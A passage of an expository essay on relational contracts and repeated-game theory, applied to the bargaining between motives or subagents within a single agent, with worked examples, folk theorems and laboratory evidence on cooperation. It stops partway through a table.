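# Relational contracts inside an agent: how repeated interaction can enforce deals without a court

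## What would hold the parts of one agent to a deal?

A relational contract is an informal agreement that the parties keep, without a court or other outsider to enforce it, because they value their future dealings with one another. The term comes from legal scholars of the 1960s and 1970s, who observed how much long-term business relied on such agreements. Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, traces the mathematics to the late 1950s, when game theorists began to study games that the same players play repeatedly. Economists later used it to explain why a firm keeps up its quality for repeat customers, and why well-paid employees work hard even when nobody could prove in court that they had slacked. Most of this literature concerns firms, suppliers and workers, but the theory may also apply inside a single agent if its behaviour results from several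 parts whose interests partly conflict.

In his essay *Coalitional agency*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo treats an agent's goals as subagents that look after their own interests and bargain over how the agent's goals should change as it learns. His account allows for binding agreements between subagents, and he asks what would make them binding when nobody outside enforces them. Later versions of an agent may face strong pressure to break the commitments of earlier versions, especially if the earlier version was badly mistaken and the commitment has become burdensome. The earlier version was usually also too limited to predict whether its successor would comply. Ngo thinks this rules out the standard argument from functional decision theory, which can justify keeping a burdensome promise when the other side can predict whether one would keep it.

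Ngo's tentative answer appeals to symmetry. If I break my past self's commitments, what stops my future self from breaking mine? Keeping commitments might then be a Schelling point, or focal point, which is an option that parties converge on because each expects the others to choose it. Ngo calls all of this "speculative and vague" and makes finding out whether such a point exists a goal of further research. However, a focal point can only settle which of several stable arrangements the parties adopt, and cannot make an arrangement stable. If a self does better by breaking its commitment whatever its successors then do, the expectation that it will keep the commitment gives it no reason to do so. The answer therefore first needs an account of when a self benefits from keeping a deal, which the theory of repeated games was developed to provide.

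### What counts as a part

A subagent, or part, is a component of an agent that we can describe as having its own interests and some influence over what the whole agent does. A composite agent is one whose behaviour results from how its subagents interact.

The most familiar subagents are a person's lasting motives. Plato argued in the *Republic* that when a thirsty man holds back from drinking, something in him other than thirst must be stopping him. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) use a modern version of this idea in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, where a person has both wishes for productive work and cooperation and impulses toward domination or violence.

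One can also divide a person into selves at different times. The self that sets an alarm for seven wants to get up then, but the self that hears it ring may want to keep sleeping. *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control*, a philosophical chapter on weakness of will, starts with Aristotle's question of how someone can intentionally act against his own best judgement. It connects this question to choice over time and to the prisoner's dilemma, the game described below.

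An agent's parts can also be biological, such as genes. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nowak (2006) says that genomes, cells and multicellular organisms all depend on cooperation, in which selfish replicators give up some of their own reproduction to help one another. Genes have no desires or foresight, so a gene's "interest" is shorthand for whatever would leave more copies of it. Natural selection plays the role that choice plays in a person.

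Treating an agent as several parts can explain some preferences that the usual model of a rational agent, which has no parts, does not fit. The usual model assigns a number, called utility, to each outcome, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. The online essay *Why Subagents?* describes someone who likes both mushroom and pepperoni pizza and always prefers to keep whichever one they already have. No utility function over toppings produces this pattern, but two subagents do if one favours mushrooms, the other favours pepperoni, and either can veto a swap.

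It is harder to explain how the parts add up to an agent. *Hierarchical Agency*, another online essay, claims that no good mathematical formalism yet exists for a larger agent composed of smaller ones. It calls for a theory in which the whole is the same type of object as its members, and it rejects models in which the members vote and the result is merely a "contract". The theory of relational contracts does not meet this requirement. It describes an arrangement among players and can be used to work out whether the arrangement would last, but it leaves open whether the arrangement is itself a player.

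### Two parts that share a person's time

Suppose two parts of a person, a motive to work and a motive to rest, share control of the person's day under a plan that gives each certain hours. Each day, each part either keeps to the plan or grabs more time than it allows. If both keep to it, each gets a payoff of 3. If both grab, the day is disrupted and each gets 1. If only one grabs, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the table, the first number in each cell is the work motive's payoff.

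| | Rest motive keeps | Rest motive grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **Work motive keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Work motive grabs** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A single day of this kind is the stage game, the interaction that the parties may later repeat. If the day is not repeated, the work motive does better by grabbing, whatever the rest motive does. If the rest motive keeps to the plan, grabbing yields 5 and keeping yields 3. If the rest motive grabs, grabbing yields 1 and keeping yields 0. If the work motive is unsure and expects the rest motive to keep with probability *p*, grabbing has an expected utility of 1 + 4*p* and keeping has an expected utility of 3*p*, so grabbing is better by 1 + *p* for any *p*. The rest motive has the same payoffs, so both grab.

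This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own action. It is the game's only equilibrium, and it leaves each part with 1 when each could have had 3. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma. A promise made at breakfast does not change the payoffs, so it does not change the result.

### Fines, shared interests and future dealings

An outsider could fix this with a penalty. If the outsider took more than 2 from any part that grabbed, each part would do better by keeping to the plan, whether the other part kept to it or grabbed. This is external enforcement, and most contracts between people use some of it. A well-known weakness is that an enforcer can act only on what it can verify.

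Watson gives an example of the loss this can cause. A worker can put effort into one of three projects. The best costs him 11 and earns the manager 19, a joint gain of 8. A cheap project costs him 1 and an expensive one costs him 22, and each has a joint gain of 6. The manager sees which project the worker chose, but a court sees only a signal, which is high half the time for the best project, a quarter of the time for the cheap one and always for the expensive one. If the contract promises a bonus whenever the signal is high, the bonus must be at least 40 for the worker to prefer the best project to the cheap one, and at most 22 for him to prefer it to the expensive one. No bonus meets both conditions, so the court cannot secure the best choice, even though the worker and the manager both know whether he made it.

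Deals are harder to enforce inside an agent because no court can take evidence from a motive. A person can get some outside help, for example by leaving money with a friend who will give it away if the work is late, but the friend sees only the late work and not the conflict between motives that caused it. Watson also remarks that all enforcement is self-enforcement at some level, because a society's enforcers are themselves parties to arrangements that somebody has to keep. Deals between the parts of one agent depend on self-enforcement from the start.

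A deal needs no enforcement if the parts care enough about the same things. Suppose each part values the other's payoff as much as its own. If the other part keeps the deal, keeping is worth 6 and grabbing 5. If the other part grabs, keeping is worth 5 and grabbing 2. Either way, neither part is tempted to grab. With these payoffs, any weight above two thirds on the other's payoff is enough.

Every part can be better off inside the arrangement than outside it without the parts sharing interests this strongly. Lee and colleagues study this weaker condition. They represent an agent as a probability distribution that puts more weight on the outcomes it favours. To combine several agents, they raise each one's probabilities to a power that reflects its influence, multiply the results and rescale them to sum to one. A member gains if the average logarithm of its own probabilities is higher under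 the combined distribution than under its own. When there are only two possible outcomes, two members with different distributions can never both gain. With three or more outcomes, all members can sometimes gain, but for some collections of agents no choice of powers makes this happen.

Suppose two equally influential parts each put probability 0.7 on a compromise, 0.299 on their own favourite and 0.001 on the other's favourite. Combining them puts about 0.95 on the compromise and raises each part's score from about −0.62 to −0.53, so both have reason to join. But the model doesn't cover whether a part that has joined could do better still by cheating. In the example of the shared day it could, because each part gets 3 with the plan and 1 without it, but can get 5 by cheating.

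The remaining way to enforce a deal is through future dealings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry explains that repetition lets a player use its current move to reward or punish what the other did earlier. Suppose each part keeps to the plan as long as the other has, and grabs every day once the other has grabbed. A part that cheats gets 5 instead of 3 today, but from tomorrow it gets 1 a day instead of 3. An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it at every point, given what would follow a breach.

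Whether this deal is self-enforcing depends on how much the parties value future payoffs. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a party gives to the next period relative to the present one. In the notation of MIT OpenCourseWare's *Game Theory* lectures, a player's total payoff is the sum of δ<sup>*t*</sup> times its payoff in period *t*, so with δ at 0.9, a payoff of 3 counts for 2.7 if it comes one period later and about 2.4 if it comes two periods later. The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next period. A party's continuation value is what it expects to get from the next period onward, and a threat works by lowering that value.

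Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two parts that each expect the other to grab every day will both grab, and this is also an equilibrium, however patient they are. Ngo's focal point is best used here, to explain why parts that could settle into either pattern might settle into cooperation.

### What the theory presupposes of a part

The parts must have distinct interests, so that each part's gains and losses can be identified separately. For two genes, we can measure these by counting copies, but it is much less clear what the 3 and the 5 would measure for two motives in one person. An observer who is free to invent parts and payoffs can make almost any behaviour look like a bargain.

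Past conduct must also leave some trace, or the other parts can't respond to it. Ngo assumes more than this in *Coalitional agency*, where subagents have situational awareness, though he concedes that this is less plausible for lower-level ones. A repeated game needs only that later behaviour depends on earlier behaviour. That dependence could come from reasoning, habit, or the evolutionary process that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, in which strategies with higher payoffs leave more descendants.

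A part must also be able to withhold cooperation. This condition is hardest to meet for commitments between successive selves, because last year's self is gone and cannot take anything away from a successor who ignores its wishes. Only future selves could punish the breach, by treating the present self's commitments as it treated those of past selves. The same condition applies to goals. Ngo expects that a goal which gained influence early could keep it while other goals become far more intelligent, but the theory of repeated games implies that it could do so only if it still controlled something the others needed.

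Finally, the parts must not know which round is the last. If they know they will share exactly twenty days, both grab on the twentieth, because there is no future to protect. What they do on the nineteenth then cannot affect the twentieth, so both grab on the nineteenth too, and the same reasoning runs back to the first day. The MIT OpenCourseWare lectures also start the analysis of the finite game from the last period, because the solution must be a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by deviating after any history, so that every threat is one the player would carry out. This unravelling depends on the stage game having a single equilibrium, as the prisoner's dilemma does. An end that is certain but has no known date lowers δ without causing the unravelling.

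### Leaving without going anywhere

A party's outside option is what it gets if the agreement ends. A supplier who is cheated, for example, can find another customer. The term sounds odd when applied to the parts of one agent, because a motive cannot move to another person and a liver cell has nowhere else to live.

For the parts of an agent, leaving a deal can mean what failing to agree means in Watson's basic model. The parties stay in the same game with the same actions open to them and lose only their coordination. They make no transfers and fall back on an equilibrium of the game as it was before any contract. For the work motive and the rest motive, this means going back to grabbing, which gets them 1 each. Neither can be forced below 1 while it holds its share of control, because grabbing gets it at least 1 whatever the other does. In a person, this might look like evenings lost to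 half-hearted work, and in a body, like cells that stop restraining their own division.

The fallback is an assumption of the model. Watson notes that when a game has several equilibria, or none, the theorist has to say what would follow a breakdown. That choice affects how well a deal holds. If the two parts could manage 2 each without a plan, a part that broke the plan would still gain an extra 2 today but would lose only 1 a day afterwards, so the plan would be harder to sustain.

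## When is the future worth enough to stop cheating?

Suppose the work motive and the rest motive both follow grim trigger, the rule of keeping to the plan until somebody grabs and grabbing every day after that. A part that always keeps gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which sums to 3/(1 − δ). A part that grabs today gets 5 now and 1 on every later day, which sums to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping is at least as good as grabbing if

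3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so the deal holds if δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. The numerator is the one-day gain from cheating, and the denominator is that gain plus the 2 that a cheater loses on each later day. If the parts could get 2 each without a plan, the threshold would rise to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2) = 2/3.

This calculation tests only one way of cheating. A part might instead cheat today, keep the deal tomorrow and cheat again next week, and there are infinitely many such schemes. The one-shot deviation principle means we don't have to check them all. With discounting, a set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when no player can gain, after any history, by departing from its strategy for one period and then returning to it. If a scheme with endless departures were profitable, it would still be profitable when cut off at some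 distant date, because discounting makes the payoffs after that date tiny. The last departure in the shortened scheme is then either profitable by itself or can be dropped without loss. Repeating this step backward leads to a single departure that is profitable by itself.

Grim trigger needs only two checks. If neither part has grabbed yet, keeping is at least as good as grabbing when δ ≥ 1/2. If either has, the other part will grab every day regardless, so grabbing gets 1 and keeping gets 0. Each part is therefore willing to carry out the threat.

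Under the better-known rule of tit-for-tat, a part starts by keeping the deal and then copies the other's last move. This rule fails the test with these payoffs. After one cheat, the two parts take turns grabbing, and the part that grabs first gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If δ is below 2/3, that sequence is worth more than a steady 3, so a part gains by cheating. If δ is above 2/3, the sequence is worth less than a steady 3, and since the victim would get the same sequence by retaliating, it does better to forgive.

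### What raises the discount factor

δ is higher when the arrangement is less likely to end. If a part values tomorrow's payoff at 0.95 of today's and there is a 10% chance that the arrangement ends overnight, δ is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. If that chance is 50%, δ is 0.475, which is below the threshold of 1/2, so the plan fails. If the parts value tomorrow's payoff as much as today's, the expected length of the arrangement is 1/(1 − δ) days, so the threshold means that they must expect to share at least two days, counting today.

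More frequent dealings also help. Suppose the parts divide their time by the week, and next week's payoffs count 0.4 times as much as this week's. A part that cheats then gains for a whole week before the other responds, and the plan fails. If they divide their time by the day instead, the weight on the next day is the seventh root of 0.4, about 0.88, and the plan holds easily. This assumes that each part can see clearly what the other did every day.

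### From ordinary bad play to harsher punishment

Results that generalise this reasoning are called folk theorems, because game theorists knew the basic idea before anyone published it. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) gives an early version with discounting. If some combination of actions gives every party a higher average payoff than one of the stage game's Nash equilibria does, then a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game yields those payoffs when δ is close enough to 1. The parties follow a general form of grim trigger, in which everyone plays that stage-game equilibrium forever after any deviation. Friedman considered only Nash equilibria of the repeated game, but Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, point out that his strategies are also subgame-perfect.

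The theorem covers very unequal deals. Suppose the work motive may grab every second day while the rest motive always keeps. The work motive then averages 4 a day and the rest motive 1.5. Because 1.5 is still more than the 1 it would get from mutual grabbing, the rest motive accepts the arrangement if δ is at least about 0.84.

In the shared day, neither part can hold the other below what it gets from mutual grabbing, but in other games the parties can do more damage. Suppose each part can also shut the day down, for instance by making the person too anxious to work or rest. A part that shuts the day down gets −2, whether or not the other does the same. A part that doesn't gets 0 if the other does. Neither part would choose to shut down a single day, so mutual grabbing remains the only equilibrium of the stage game. But each part's minmax payoff, the lowest to which the other can hold it,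 has fallen from 1 to 0.

A threat to shut down every day forever is not credible, because the punisher would lose 2 a day to deprive the cheat of 3. One could threaten to punish the punisher for failing to act, and then to punish whoever fails to punish the punisher, but Fudenberg and Maskin give an example where this chain of threats fails. In their example, the punisher suffers more than the player being punished, so each further threat must be more severe than the last, but discounting limits how severe even an endless punishment can be.

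Two players can solve the problem by making the punishment mutual and temporary. After any deviation, each player holds the other to its minmax payoff for a fixed number of periods, and then both return to the plan. Any further deviation restarts the count. This way, two sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each more than its minmax payoff.

In the shared day, one day of shutdown can be enough to deter cheating. A part that cheats gets 5 today and −2 tomorrow instead of 3 on both days, so cheating gains nothing if 5 − 2δ ≤ 3 + 3δ, which gives δ ≥ 0.4. The part must also be willing to go through with the shutdown. If it refuses, it gets 0 and faces another shutdown the next day. If it complies, it loses 2 and then returns to 3 a day, which is worth it if 3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, again δ ≥ 0.4. The harsher punishment therefore lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4.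 But it also hurts both parts, so they might agree to skip it. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) addresses this problem.

Harsher punishments can support worse arrangements as well as better ones. An average payoff of 0.5 each is now above the minmax, so two patient parts can get stuck in a pattern that leaves both worse off than if they grabbed every day.

### When one part cannot be punished alone

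Mutual punishment does not extend to three or more parties, because there may be no set of actions that holds all of them to their minmax payoffs at once. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore reward the punishers. The others hold the cheat to its minmax payoff long enough to wipe out its gain, then each receives a small permanent bonus that the cheat does not get. A punisher that shirks loses its bonus and becomes the next target.

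This works only if the parties can raise one party's payoff without also raising the cheat's. Fudenberg and Maskin's full-dimensionality condition guarantees this. It requires the set of feasible payoffs that give everyone more than their minmax to have *n* dimensions when plotted with one axis for each of the *n* parties. For three parties, the set must be a solid region rather than a flat sheet or a line. Under this condition, sufficiently patient parties can sustain every payoff combination in the set.

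Their counterexample has three players who always receive the same payoff. Each chooses between two options, and all get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different options, so the minmax payoff is 0. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4, however patient the players are. In any round, at least two players must choose the same option with probability at least 1/2, so the third can get at least 1/4 by choosing it too. In later rounds, the third gets at least the worst equilibrium payoff. The worst equilibrium payoff is therefore at least a weighted average of 1/4 and itself, so it cannot be below 1/4.

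Punishing a cheat is harder when some, but not all, of an agent's parts always gain and lose together. Suppose this is true of a motive for exercise and a motive for health, but not of a motive for leisure. If the exercise motive breaks a plan, the leisure motive cannot punish it without also hurting the health motive. The plan cannot reward the health motive for helping with the punishment either, because the exercise motive would receive the same reward. The parts can still use Friedman's milder threat of returning to an equilibrium of the stage game, since no part needs a reward for doing so.

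### Why only the worst punishment matters

Dilip Abreu showed in the 1980s that players in a repeated game don't need a different punishment for each offence. As Fudenberg and Maskin describe his result, any outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium can also be sustained by one fixed punishment per player, the equilibrium that is worst for that player. The others switch to it after any deviation by that player, regardless of what happened before.

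If a credible threat keeps a party to the plan, a more severe credible threat will too. So to check whether a deal can last, we need the plan and each party's payoff in its worst equilibrium. The deal holds if, at every point, each party's immediate gain from cheating is no larger than δ times the difference between its continuation value under the plan and its worst equilibrium payoff. In the shutdown example with δ at 0.4, a party that cheats has a continuation value of exactly 0, its minmax payoff. No punishment can go lower, so no smaller δ could sustain full cooperation.

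### Known endings and unequal patience

The folk theorems assume no known last day, because cooperation over a fixed twenty days unravels from the end. Fudenberg and Maskin mention two exceptions.

The first case arises when the stage game has several equilibria. Suppose the parts can also quarrel, which gives each −2, and a part that stops quarreling on its own does even worse, so quarreling is a second equilibrium. On the twentieth and last day, they can both grab if the plan has held and quarrel if it has not. A part that cheats on the nineteenth day gains 2 and loses 3 the next day, so the plan survives until the last day if δ is at least 2/3.

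The second exception arises when each part is unsure what kind of part the other is. Suppose each thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will stubbornly follow grim trigger, perhaps out of habit, even when cheating would get it more. If there is no discounting and *n* days remain, counting today, a part that cheats can get at most 5 today and 1 on each later day, or *n* + 4 in all. A part that follows grim trigger gets 3*n* if the other is stubborn, and at worst *n* − 1 if it is not. When these are weighted by 5% and 95%, following grim trigger is better whenever at least fifty days remain, so in a year-long plan both parts can cooperate for more than ten months. Fudenberg and Maskin warn that the result depends on the kind of stubbornness assumed, and that different kinds, each very unlikely, can support any outcome that the infinite game allows.

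Their theorems also assume that all parties are equally patient, which seems unlikely for the parts of a person. If the parts have different discount factors, each must meet the threshold separately, so the plan holds only if the least patient part meets it. But unequal patience also lets the parts trade, because the impatient one can take more now and give back more later. Suppose δ is 0.9 for the work motive and 0.5 for the rest motive. The rest motive takes the whole first day, both keep to the plan on the second, the work motive takes the third and fourth, and the plan then resumes. Both prefer this to a steady 3 a day. Over the four days, the discounted total is 6.5 instead of 5.6 for the rest motive and 10.4 instead of 10.3 for the work motive.

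The plan fails on the third day, when the rest motive has to start reciprocating. Two days of 0 followed by the plan are worth 1.5 to it, and grabbing from then on is worth 2, so it defaults. Ehud Lehrer and Ady Pauzner proved in 1999 that both features are general. Trade over time usually lets parties with different discount factors reach payoffs that equally patient parties could not. But some of these trades cannot be enforced, however patient the parties are, even when everyone gets more than their minmax payoff.

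### What people do when cooperation could last

At δ = 0.9, the equal plan, the plan that favours the work motive, its mirror image and daily grabbing are all equilibria. The folk theorems show that each could last, but not which one the parts will settle into. Economists have therefore run laboratory experiments, where they set δ by letting chance decide after each round whether the same pair of people plays another.

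The first such experiments, in 1978 and 1983, found only a weak effect of δ, but their subjects played against a programmed opponent. In 2005, Dal Bó had 390 students play prisoner's dilemmas for money against a series of partners (*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*). In half the sessions, a four-sided die ended each game at random. In the other half, games had a known length equal to the expected length of the random ones. After a few practice games, students cooperated about 9% of the time in one-round games, 27% when the chance of another round was 1/2 and 37% when it was 3/4.

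Comparing open-ended games with fixed-length ones shows that the chance of future rounds affected cooperation, not just the number of rounds. In the fourth round, 35% of students cooperated if the game might continue and 11% if they knew it was the last round. Students seemed to anticipate this, since first-round cooperation was 46% in the open-ended games and 35% in the four-round ones. The first-round rate in the four-round games was still well above the zero that unravelling predicts.

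Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs with thresholds of about 0.54 and 0.45, just above and just below 1/2. With a continuation probability of 1/2, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds under the first set, where permanent punishment could not sustain cooperation, and in 19% under the second, where it could. The threshold clearly matters, but cooperation remained far below the full cooperation that was possible.

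One explanation is that the threshold assumes each player is certain of the other's strategy. In the shared day, the condition δ ≥ 1/2 does not include the 0 that a part gets when it keeps and the other grabs. A part that is unsure about the other will care about that payoff. Economists account for this with risk dominance. Cooperation is risk dominant if grim trigger does at least as well as always grabbing against a partner equally likely to follow either strategy. For the shared day, this requires δ ≥ 0.6. If a part that kept alone got −10 instead of 0, the original threshold would stay at 1/2, but the risk-dominance threshold would rise to about 0.87.

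Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested both thresholds with 266 students, who each played between 23 and 77 repeated games. If only one player defected, the defector got 50 points and the partner got 12. Mutual defection gave each player 25 points, and mutual cooperation gave each 32, 40 or 48. The table gives the two thresholds and the share of students who cooperated in the first round, averaged over all games.

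| Payoff for mutual cooperation | 32 | 40 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest δ at which cooperation is an equilibrium | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Lowest δ at which cooperation is risk dominant | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Cooperation with δ = 1/2 | 10% | 19% | 39% |
| Cooperation with δ = 3/4 | 26% | 61% | 85% |

Experience widened the differences. Where cooperation was not an equilibrium, it fell from 29% in the earliest games to about 6% in late ones. Where it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, it fell from 31% to 22%. Where it was both an equilibrium and risk dominant, it rose from 47% to 71%, though in three of those nine sessions it was lower in the last game than in the first.

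Dal Bó and Fréchette's wider survey supports this picture. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016, published in a journal in 2018) pooled 15 papers with 2,415 subjects. By the fifteenth game, 53% of subjects cooperated in the first round where cooperation was an equilibrium, compared with 17% where it was not. Most of the subjects came from experiments by Dal Bó, Fréchette or both, but the main results also hold in other people's data. The early results may have been weak because subjects in those experiments played only one repeated game per treatment. For the payoffs used in 1978, the survey's estimates imply that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases cooperation by 13 percentage points in a first game and by 61 points in a fifteenth.

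The survey also found that always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat account for most behaviour, so many people do punish defection, as the theory requires. Yet tit-for-tat is common even though its threats are generally not credible, which suggests that people do not work out subgame-perfect strategies. Parts of an agent could likewise cooperate by following simple habits of retaliation.

*Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* (Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, 2024) compares the two thresholds using a larger pool of data, from 161 sessions with 2,612 participants. Average cooperation was 10.5% where it was not an equilibrium, 18.6% where it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, and 53.6% where it was both. Crossing the equilibrium threshold alone therefore made little difference. The best simple predictor of cooperation was how far δ lay above the threshold for risk dominance.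 Cooperation tended to grow during a session if δ was more than 0.15 above that threshold and to decline if δ was below it. In the shared day, cooperation would therefore tend to grow if δ was above 0.75, although equilibrium requires only 0.5. At 0.75, a part does better by trusting the other if it thinks there is at least a 20% chance that the other follows grim trigger. At 0.55, that chance would have to be at least 69%.

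Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder explain the pattern with a simple learning model, in which people open with cooperation more often if it brought high payoffs in earlier games. When they simulated 10,000 successive games with intermediate margins, cooperation rates still ranged from 0% to 79% across groups. So groups that start out the same can end up with different habits because of early luck. If the parts of an agent learn in a similar way, two agents with the same motives might settle into different arrangements.

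Researchers can test the role of doubt about the other player by letting people talk. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021) chose a game in which ongoing cooperation was below 1%, although it could be sustained in equilibrium. When players could exchange free-form messages before the game, 95% cooperated at the start and 80% continued to. Promises let players coordinate on an equilibrium that already existed, whereas in a one-day game they change nothing. The effect disappeared when Vespa and colleagues lowered δ until cooperation was only just an equilibrium.

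## How can parts keep promises they could not spell out?

In the shared day and in the laboratory games, each player had two options, and everyone knew which one counted as keeping the deal. Most promises are vaguer, such as a worker's promise to do a good job or a person's resolution to take her health more seriously. Economists call an agreement an incomplete contract if it does not specify what each party must do in every circumstance.

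### Conduct that only the parties can judge

Contracts leave out some terms, like the choice of project in Watson's example, because no outsider could verify them, and others because nobody could describe them in advance. *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment* (MacLeod and Malcomson, 2023) quotes Malcomson's 1981 observation that employment contracts may fix the hours of work but rarely specify exactly what the worker must do, because people cannot think of every contingency that might matter, let alone write them all down. An employer may even leave out terms that a court could check at no cost, and *Strategic Incomplete Contracts* (2014) works out when this would benefit the employer.

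Firms often manage well with incomplete contracts. Malcomson (2010), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, describes what Stewart Macaulay found when he studied dealings between American firms in the early 1960s. A buyer would order goods on a form with its standard terms on the back, and the supplier would acknowledge the order on a form with different terms. Nobody reconciled the two, which worried the lawyers. The buyers and sellers assumed they would sort out any problem because they did so much business together.

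Even when an agreement is vague, the parties need a shared idea of what would break it. *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts* (MacLeod, 2006) gives the example of a shipment of fruit that arrives on time but in poor condition because the truck's air conditioning failed through no fault of the seller. If the seller promised good fruit, she has broken her promise and her reputation may suffer. If the deal instead set a full price for good fruit and a lower one for damaged fruit, she breaks it only if she refuses the lower price. Similarly, if illness ruins a planned day of work, whether the work motive has cheated the other motives depends on whether it owed them a finished chapter or an honest attempt.

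Most formal models avoid this difficulty by using one quantity, such as effort or quality, to represent everything one party controls and the other cares about. The parties don't have to describe good performance in advance, but both have to recognise it afterwards. This is a strong assumption for the parts of a person, because two motives might never agree on whether an afternoon of aimless reading was work.

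### How large a reward can a promise support?

Economists in the early 1980s explained unsupervised effort mainly by high wages. A worker who earns more than he could elsewhere, and who will be dismissed if he shirks, has a reason to work hard. In 1987, Clive Bull studied bonuses that a firm pays after seeing the work, though no court could make it pay. Here the firm is the one tempted to cheat, but it pays the bonus to protect its reputation with workers. Two years later, MacLeod and Malcomson combined both incentives in one model.

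Suppose a worker can make an effort each day that lowers his payoff by 0.5 and raises his manager's by 1. Neither gets anything if they part, and the discount factor δ is 0.5. A payoff of 1 every day from tomorrow onward is worth δ/(1 − δ) today, which is 1 here.

The manager could pay a fixed wage of 1 each morning. The worker then gains 0.5 a day. If he shirks, he saves 0.5 in effort today but loses future gains worth 0.5. Or she could pay no wage but a bonus of 0.5 each evening. She then gains 0.5 a day, and if she withholds the bonus, she saves 0.5 today but loses future gains worth 0.5. Both deals only just hold, and so does any mixture of the two.

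MacLeod and Malcomson's central result is that this holds generally. When the parties can pay each other, only the sum of their losses from a breakdown matters, not which of them would lose, because a manager with a lot to lose can credibly promise a large bonus. So at least one party must be strictly better off inside the relationship than outside it. In a labour market, this means that some workers who want jobs at the going terms can't find them, or that some firms can't fill their vacancies.

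Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, extended the analysis to cases where effort or its cost is hidden. His central constraint limits how much discretionary payments can vary with performance. Let *B* be the largest bonus that the manager may owe at the end of a day, and *F* the largest fine that the worker may owe. Suppose that any refusal to pay ends the relationship. If the manager gains *g* a day from the relationship compared with her outside option, she pays the bonus only if

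*B* ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × *g*.

If the worker gains *h* a day compared with his outside option, he pays the fine only if

*F* ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × *h*.

Adding these gives

*B* + *F* ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (*g* + *h*).

The left side is the spread between the best and worst payments the worker might face. The *g* + *h* on the right is the surplus, the amount the two gain together each day beyond their outside options. Any spread within this limit is enforceable, because a fixed daily wage can divide the surplus so that each party has enough to lose.

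We can use this to calculate how much effort a deal can sustain. Suppose an effort of *e* produces output worth *e* and costs the worker *e*²/2. The joint gain *e* − *e*²/2 is largest when *e* is 1. A worker who shirks saves *e*²/2, so the spread must be at least that much. If neither party gets anything outside, the constraint is

*e*²/2 ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (*e* − *e*²/2),

which simplifies to *e* ≤ 2δ. The best effort therefore needs δ to be at least 1/2. Below that, the deal doesn't fail altogether but supports less effort. If δ is 0.3, for instance, the most it can sustain is 0.6.

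### Why the terms can stay the same every day

In the previous section, some plans moved through phases, such as a day of shutdown followed by a return to the plan. Levin shows that when payments are possible, the best contract can often be stationary, with the same terms every day. Suppose a plan rewards good work today with better terms tomorrow. The manager could instead pay the worker the value of those better terms this evening, and both could start tomorrow on the terms that are best for them jointly. The promise to pay is no harder to enforce than the promise of better terms, because both depend on the same future surplus.

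Levin finds that, because the spread is limited, the best contract has only two levels of pay when results depend partly on luck. Any result that is more likely when the worker has tried hard earns the highest payment, and any other result earns the lowest. Payments in between would leave part of the permitted spread unused, weakening the incentive.

A different problem arises if the worker's costs vary and only he knows them. Ideally he would work harder on easy days, but he would need extra pay to reveal that a day was easy, and the spread may be too small to allow this. Levin finds that it can then be best to ask for the same inefficient effort every day.

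Performance is harder to reward when only one party can assess it. Suppose only the manager can judge the work. If calling it poor saves her the bonus and has no other consequence, she will always call it poor. To keep her honest, she must lose as much by giving a poor assessment as by paying the bonus. One way is to end the relationship after a poor assessment. If the future relationship is worth 0.4 to her and the bonus is also 0.4, she either pays 0.4 and keeps the worker or saves 0.4 and loses him. She gains nothing by lying, and the worker still has a reason to try.

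Ending a deal at the first poor result has a drawback, because even a hard-working person sometimes gets one. If effort leads to a good result on 95% of days, such a deal lasts twenty days on average, but if it does so on only half the days, the deal lasts two. MacLeod distinguishes goods that usually perform as expected from innovative ones, such as research, where failure is normal and success is occasional. Ending the deal after one failure would suit the first kind far better than the second. The parties could make the deal last longer by counting only very bad results as poor, but this may weaken the worker's incentive. A person who abandons an exercise plan after one bad week may suffer a similar loss, if the motive behind the plan was doing its part and the week was unlucky.

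### How a better fallback can destroy a deal

The surplus in Levin's constraint depends on the outside options as well as on the deal. Suppose the manager and the worker could get 0.2 a day between them if they parted. The most productive deal yields 0.5 a day, so they now have only 0.3 a day to lose. To sustain an effort of 1, they need

0.5 ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × 0.3,

which raises the threshold for δ from 0.5 to 0.625. The table gives the highest sustainable effort for several values of δ.

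| δ | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort with outside options worth 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
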